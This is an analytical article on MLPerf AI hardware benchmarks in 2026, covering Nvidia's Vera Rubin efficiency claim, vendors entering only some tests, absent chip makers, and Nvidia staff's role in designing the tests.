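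Rolling submission is the change that most directly addresses staleness. Kanter (2026), in *MLPerf Endpoints Session at GTC on March 19th at noon*, told members they would be able to publish results at any time, "e.g. for a conference, launch event, etc." This should give buyers more recent results, and it also lets marketing departments choose the date. MLCommons says review and audits will remain. The fixed rounds have not ended yet; Inference v6.1 followed in September 2026.

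Testing through an API makes it more important to check the answers, because a provider can gain speed by lowering quality. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted services with the firm's own running copies of the same models, and 24 of the services scored significantly worse. Possible reasons include less precise arithmetic, limits on answer length, and bugs.

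Endpoints v1.0, from November 2026, includes a test in which AI agents work through coding and business tasks over many turns. Workato, a software company that contributed some of the tasks, says the test has more than 900 such sessions and checks accuracy at three levels so that a system can't win by cutting its answers short. According to NVIDIA (2026), the test compares an agent's calls to outside tools with reference values during the speed run, and a separate test measures whether the model can still fix real software problems. In a talk on the redesign, summarised by Tech Field Day, Kanter acknowledged that judging the quality of generative AI is complex.

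MLPerf's rules also affect how companies present these results. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published a post advertising 6,496 tokens per second per GPU from Endpoints v0.7. CoreWeave explains in the footnotes that MLCommons verified the system's total of 441,740 tokens per second, while the figure per GPU is an "unverified metric" that the company calculated by dividing the total by 68 GPUs. The arithmetic is correct, but the post's opening paragraph gives both figures in one sentence, and readers have to reach the footnotes to learn that only the total passed review.

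### Nvidia's tenfold claim

On 16 November 2026, Koparkar announced on Nvidia's blog that the new Vera Rubin NVL72 system delivers "more than 10x" the throughput per watt of the GB300 NVL72. The claim concerns Kimi K3, a large open model, in the agent test of Endpoints v1.0. Nvidia gives the underlying figures in a footnote:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators used | 32 | 48 |
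| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Interactivity (tokens per second per user) | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests) | Up to 4.7 seconds | Up to 2.3 seconds |

Dividing throughput by power gives about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt for Vera Rubin and about 37 for the GB300. The ratio is about 11, so the arithmetic supports the claim.

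Vera Rubin was handling 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 was handling 48. This difference is fair in itself, because Nvidia compared how much work each system could do while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second, and serving more users at that speed is a real advantage. But the Vera Rubin result is almost exactly at that minimum, while the GB300 result is some way above it. The GB300 might have handled more requests if it had slowed down to 50, which the published comparison doesn't account for, so the true gap at 50 may be somewhat smaller.

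Koparkar says the comparison is "at the same response speed", but this is only roughly true, and only of the rate at which tokens arrive. Users of the Vera Rubin system could wait about twice as long for the first token. If a customer required 90% of first tokens within three seconds, this Vera Rubin result would not qualify. It is also unclear which kind of power the figures refer to. Nvidia's technical article refers to provisioned power, which is what a data centre sets aside for a machine, but its footnote refers to operating power, which would normally mean what the machine draws.

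When Nvidia advertised the comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Vera Rubin one. In the fixed rounds, rivals check results before publication, but Nvidia advertised this one while the review was still going on. Nvidia labelled the Vera Rubin result provisional and subject to change after peer review, although the opening of Koparkar's post gives the tenfold gain without that warning. It is unclear whether MLCommons has verified the result since.

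Other tests of the same two systems give different ratios. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU in Training v6.1. vLLM (2026) puts Vera Rubin's advantage at up to 3.7 times on an MLPerf test with images and text, and Nvidia's technical article gives 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across three models in Endpoints. In August 2026, Nvidia had advertised up to 30 times per megawatt on AgentX, at 160 tokens per second per user. These figures are compatible because they cover different jobs, speeds and units. The figure closest to a buyer's own workload is more useful to them than the largest one.

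None of these ratios gives the cost of a token. Chen and colleagues estimate that electricity and data-centre rent usually make up less than 20% of the total cost of owning an AI system, and that most of the rest depends on the price of the hardware. By their reckoning, a chip that produces 20% fewer tokens per megawatt costs less than 4% more to own for the same work, other things being equal. Efficiency matters more to an operator who cannot get more power. SemiAnalysis publishes cost estimates based on its models of hardware prices and rents, but MLPerf has no equivalent. When a GTC audience member pressed Kanter on this, he conceded that total cost has been hard to standardise, partly because electricity prices vary by location, and said that MLCommons was asking the industry for ideas.

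## What do Nvidia's lead and the absent vendors say about MLPerf?

MLPerf can compare only the hardware that companies enter. Nvidia enters more of the main tests than any other chip maker, and several rivals enter few or none. Analysts were already complaining about this in 2022.

### The dispute of 2022

At an Nvidia briefing on the April 2022 Inference round, Karl Freund, founder of the analyst firm Cambrian-AI Research, asked, "Where the hell is everybody?" According to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia touts latest MLPerf AI inference results*, Freund welcomed the growing number of system makers in MLPerf but saw fewer and fewer chip makers. A server company that enters a machine with Nvidia GPUs adds a submitter but not a competing chip, so participation can grow while the choice of chips narrows. Nvidia's Dave Salvator replied that buyers needed a common measure, much as Kanter has argued.

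The Training round that November had even less competition. ZDNET's *In latest benchmark test of AI, it's mostly Nvidia competing against Nvidia* described Intel as Nvidia's only rival, and Intel's systems were much slower. Google had shared the top scores with Nvidia in June but did not take part in November, and it did not answer when ZDNET asked why.

Google's absence made the best result in one test worse. In June, its TPUs had trained an image classifier in 11.5 and 14 seconds, ahead of an Nvidia system that took 19 seconds. In November, without those two Google results, the best time was the same 19 seconds.

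The British chip startup Graphcore did explain why it stayed out. Its engineers would have needed weeks or months to prepare a submission, and its spokesman, Iain Mackenzie, told ZDNET that the returns were diminishing. He expected companies to keep overtaking each other by a few seconds with ever larger machines. He also called MLPerf's tasks "table stakes" and said Graphcore would rather work on newer methods, such as graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked items. These reasons are plausible, though a company with disappointing scores could have given the same ones. MLPerf later added a graph neural network to its Training tests, but Graphcore did not submit to the Inference round of April 2026 or the Training round of June 2026.

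Kanter told ZDNET that he "would love to see more submissions" but understood that companies had to choose where to put their engineers. He expected participation to "ebb and flow", and Google's record since then fits this fairly well. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Tae Kim (2026) notes that Google entered a TPU in the Inference round of April 2025 but not in the next two. It then entered its newer Ironwood TPU in the Training round of November 2026.

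Kanter also advised readers not to look only at the top scores, because there is "as much value in information about some of the smaller systems". This is good advice for most buyers, who will never own thousands of accelerators. But it doesn't address Freund's complaint, since the smaller systems may all use the same company's chips.

Nvidia's lead also doesn't extend to every suite. Nvidia had never entered Tiny by the end of 2022, and the French company GreenWaves had the lowest latency in an image recognition test in that autumn's round.

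### Who took part in 2026?

Kanter mistakenly announced a record of 24 organisations for Inference v6.0 in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026); insideHPC had reported 27 for the September 2025 round. Inference v6.1 did set a record in September 2026, with 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

| Round | Nvidia | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.0, April | Only platform with results for every model | AMD skipped DeepSeek R1; Google entered no Ironwood TPU |
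| Training v6.0, June | Only platform in all seven tests, and fastest in each | AMD and its partners entered tests of language models and image generation |
| Inference v6.1, September | Ahead on GPT-OSS 120B with both 8 and 72 GPUs | A cluster of 512 AMD chips came first on DeepSeek R1 |
| Training v6.1, November | Only platform in all seven tests, and fastest in each | Google returned with Ironwood TPUs |

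The June Training round shows that the number of submitters is a poor guide to competition between chips. MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a reissued press release, lists 24 organisations, 95 systems and 13 types of accelerator. But the submitters' statements, which MLCommons published alongside the results, describe accelerators from only two makers, Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia named 19 other organisations that had used its chips. The remaining four submitters used AMD's chips. They were AMD itself, the server maker MiTAC, the cloud company Vultr and the software company tiny corp. Nvidia therefore had one rival chip maker, as it had in November 2022, though AMD's entries were more competitive than Intel's had been.

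Google's name on a list of submitters can be misleading for the same reason. Kanter included Google among the 24 organisations in Inference v6.0, but Kim reports that the accelerators in that round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, so Google must have used another company's chips. In June, Google focused on the new DeepSeek V3 test, and Nvidia counted Google among its partners. Only the November round included both Google's own TPUs and the Nvidia GPUs that Google rents to customers.

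Results from additional submitters with the same chips are still useful. AMD reported that its partners' results on two language models in June were within 6% of its own, suggesting that other companies can reproduce AMD's speeds. Differences between submitters can also be much larger. In Inference v6.0, Red Hat, a software company, ran the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on Nvidia's B200 and beat the best result on the newer B300 by 50% in the server scenario, although a buyer comparing only the chips' names would have expected the B300 to be faster.

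### Reading a claim of dominance

A company can lead with the fastest system, the fastest chip, the most work per watt or the most tests entered. Different companies often lead on different measures.

HardverFokusz.hu reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips came first on DeepSeek R1 in Inference v6.1, in both the offline and server scenarios. Nvidia had tested its GB200 and GB300 systems with 288 GPUs. The AMD cluster may have belonged to a partner, since Mathews (2026), in a summary on AMD's blog, mentions only one run across several servers, with 72 GPUs and a different model.

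The fastest system used AMD chips, but it had 512 of them to Nvidia's 288, so each chip wasn't necessarily faster. To match Nvidia per chip, the AMD cluster would have needed about 78% more total throughput than Nvidia's. In April, Nvidia's 288 GPUs had produced 2,494,310 tokens per second offline, or about 8,660 each. At that rate, 512 chips would produce about 4.4 million tokens per second.

But dividing a result by the number of chips favours small systems, which is why Kanter warned against it in 2021. In the same April round, Nvidia reported 9,821 tokens per second per GPU for its 72-GPU rack, so each chip in the 288-GPU system delivered about 12% less. The loss was larger in training, where CoreWeave trained DeepSeek V3 in 5.54 minutes with 2,048 GPUs and in a record 2.02 minutes with 8,192. Four times as many chips made the job only about 2.7 times faster, which CoreWeave called "near-linear",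 and the larger cluster used about 46% more GPU time.

Companies tend to choose the measure that suits them. In April 2025, the startup MangoBoost used 32 AMD chips to beat an Nvidia result on the language model Llama 2 70B. *Nvidia dominates in gen AI benchmarks, clobbering 2 rival AI chips* quotes an email in which Salvator objected that Nvidia had used only eight chips and lost by just 3.83%. His objection was fair, since each AMD chip had delivered only about 26% of the performance of each Nvidia chip.

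But Nvidia also wins by using very large clusters. In Training v6.1, its new Vera Rubin system trained DeepSeek V3 in 4.14 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, while the older GB300 took 8.03 minutes with the same number. Yet the fastest result of the round came from the older chip, in a cluster of 10,240 GB300 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026).

Comparing systems with equal numbers of chips avoids much of this difficulty. The Decoder gives AMD's comparison of eight MI355X chips with eight of Nvidia's in Inference v6.0:

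| Model and scenario | MI355X speed relative to B200 | MI355X speed relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | About 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 115% | 82% |

AMD matched or beat Nvidia's B200 in four of the five comparisons, but matched or beat the B300 in only one of five. The results can therefore support either "AMD matches Nvidia" or "Nvidia is faster", depending on the chip and the scenario. Neither claim covers DeepSeek R1, which AMD skipped in that round.

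Ranking chips by energy efficiency instead of speed can also reverse their order. In the April 2022 Inference round, Nvidia's chips were faster than Qualcomm's AI 100 in two datacenter image tests, but the AI 100 did more work per watt in both.

In Training v6.0, the British benchmarking company Krai compared two Nvidia chips, the GH200 and the H200, using equal numbers of GPUs. The GH200 took 30–35% longer to adapt a language model but drew about 510 watts instead of 700, which works out to roughly 2–5% less energy for the job. Krai measured the power for its own comparison, so a difference this small is only suggestive.

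Counting wins favors the company that enters the most tests. The Decoder reports Nvidia's own tally of 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. The tally reflects real speed in many contested tests, but it gives equal weight to wins in tests with no rival chip. Fierce Sensors noted in 2022 that some datacenter categories had no entries from Nvidia's competitors.

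### Selective entry and absent vendors

Companies can choose their tests and may withdraw results during the review, so the published results are not a random sample of what their chips can do. Suppose a chip runs at 120%, 100%, 90%, 60% and 50% of a rival's speed in five tests, an average of 84%. If its maker enters only the first two tests, the published average is 110%. Reviewers can confirm that both results are accurate, but they have no way to correct the impression that the chip is faster overall.

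The same bias can arise when a company describes its own results. AMD wrote that its partner Oracle had matched "NVIDIA's largest 512-GPU Training submission" in June by training the image generator FLUX.1 on 512 chips. The cluster sizes matched only in that test, as NVIDIA (2026) lists DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B runs from the same round with 8,192 GPUs. AMD was also comparing the number of chips, not how long training took.

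Nvidia is also selective, especially with older products. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Blackwell Shines, AMD MI325X Debuts in Latest MLPerf* (2025) calls the twice-yearly results "The Nvidia Show" but notes that Nvidia ran only some of the tests in April 2025. Nvidia updated a single language test for the H100, which was still in wide use at the time.

A vendor's absence from an MLPerf test is weak evidence about its chip's speed. Google skipped the Training round of November 2022 just months after beating Nvidia in the image test. AMD did not enter the DeepSeek R1 test in April 2026, but told Kim that it intended to submit results in future. Mathews lists DeepSeek R1 among the models for which AMD and its partners had results by September, and AMD's chips then took first place. AMD's absence in April therefore did not mean that its chips could not run the model well at scale.

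Even so, an absence is some evidence that a chip is slow, because a company with a winning score has a good reason to publish it. Suppose that half of all new chips are slow, that makers of slow chips skip a round 80% of the time, and that makers of fast chips skip it 50% of the time. The probability that an absent chip is slow is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%. If many companies with fast chips also stay away, as in this invented example, an absence should shift a buyer's opinion only a little. Google's Trillium TPU, for instance, trailed far behind Nvidia's Blackwell in an image generation test in April 2025, and Google entered no TPU in the next Inference round. Google may have wanted to avoid another poor comparison, or it may have had better uses for its engineers.

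Cerebras, which builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, and Amazon, which designs its own Trainium chips, were both missing from Inference v6.0 and Training v6.0, for reasons that are unclear. Cerebras does publish speed claims, including one that it was more than twice as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell at inference. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* points out that Artificial Analysis measured this by sending requests to different providers, without controlling how each one ran the model. This kind of test shows what a customer of each service experiences, but it can't separate the effect of the chip from that of the number of chips, the arithmetic used or the other users on the service.

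### Who designs the tests?

Nvidia employees help to write the tests that Nvidia wins. In his message to members about Inference v6.0, Kanter thanked the small task forces that had built its new or updated tests:

| Test | Employer of the chair or co-chairs | Employers of others named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (update) and GPT-OSS 120B | Nvidia | AMD, Nvidia |
| Vision-language model (Qwen3-VL) | Nvidia | Shopify, Nvidia |
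| Text-to-video generation | Nvidia and Krai | None |
| Recommendation (DLRMv3) | Meta | None |
| Object detection (YOLOv11) | Dell | AMD |

Nvidia staff chaired or co-chaired the work on four of the six tests. The Decoder reports that Nvidia was also the only company to submit results for all the new datacenter models and scenarios. AMD skipped two of the tests with an Nvidia chair, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-VL, and entered the text-to-video test only in the Open division.

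A company in this position could gain an advantage without breaking any rule by proposing models that its software already runs well, or latency limits that suit its hardware. For example, the new interactive scenario for DeepSeek R1 requires a minimum token rate five times higher than before, which favours systems that can answer each user quickly. Engineers who build a test also understand its details before most other submitters.

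However, the causation may run the other way. A company that plans to enter every test has good reason to help build them, and Nvidia has many engineers to spare, more than half of whom work on software, according to Kim. The results also don't always favor the chair's employer. The GPT-OSS 120B test had an Nvidia chair, yet AMD's chips beat the B200 on it in both scenarios that AMD compared. By September, AMD and its partners had results for GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1, DLRMv3 and text-to-video generation. This suggests that AMD's chips could run these tests, but that AMD had needed more time for some of them. Still, a head start of several months helps when a new chip is on sale for only a year or two before its successor arrives.

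Nvidia's rivals hold influential positions too. The co-chairs of the whole Inference working group are Miro Hodak of AMD and Frank Han of Dell, which sells servers with Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Hodak helped to write AMD's guide to repeating its results, *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (2026), so he helps to make the rules and is also close to AMD's entries. The members settle the rules by consensus, so Nvidia cannot simply impose a test. AMD has publicly called MLPerf Inference the industry's "gold standard". This makes it less likely that AMD considers the tests rigged, although it advertises its own MLPerf scores and so has little to gain from attacking the benchmark.

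Deciding by consensus protects the companies that take part better than those that don't. If Cerebras or Amazon does not help choose the models and latency limits, the other companies have no commercial reason to pick ones that suit its chips. Makers of unusual hardware may then find the next round less attractive, which would leave even fewer people to argue for their needs.

The rules can also favour large systems, regardless of who made the chips. In Training v6.0, HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single Nvidia rack, initially in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up period cut this to 158 minutes, and also processing fewer examples at once cut it to 50. HPE entered the two faster results in the Open division. Settings that work for thousands of GPUs may make one rack look much slower than it needs to be. This helps companies that can assemble huge clusters, and Nvidia and its cloud partners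 have the largest ones in the results.

None of this establishes that Nvidia has bent the tests in its favour. The working groups' records would be better evidence if they showed which models and limits members had proposed, who had objected and why the group had rejected the alternatives. It is also unclear whether Nvidia has shaped MLPerf Endpoints to its advantage. Nvidia announced in April 2026 that it was driving the definition of that benchmark, and The Decoder remarked that the benchmark's focus on fast responses for AI agents suited Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin system. Readers can't tell from Kanter's count of more than 35 partners whose proposals prevailed.
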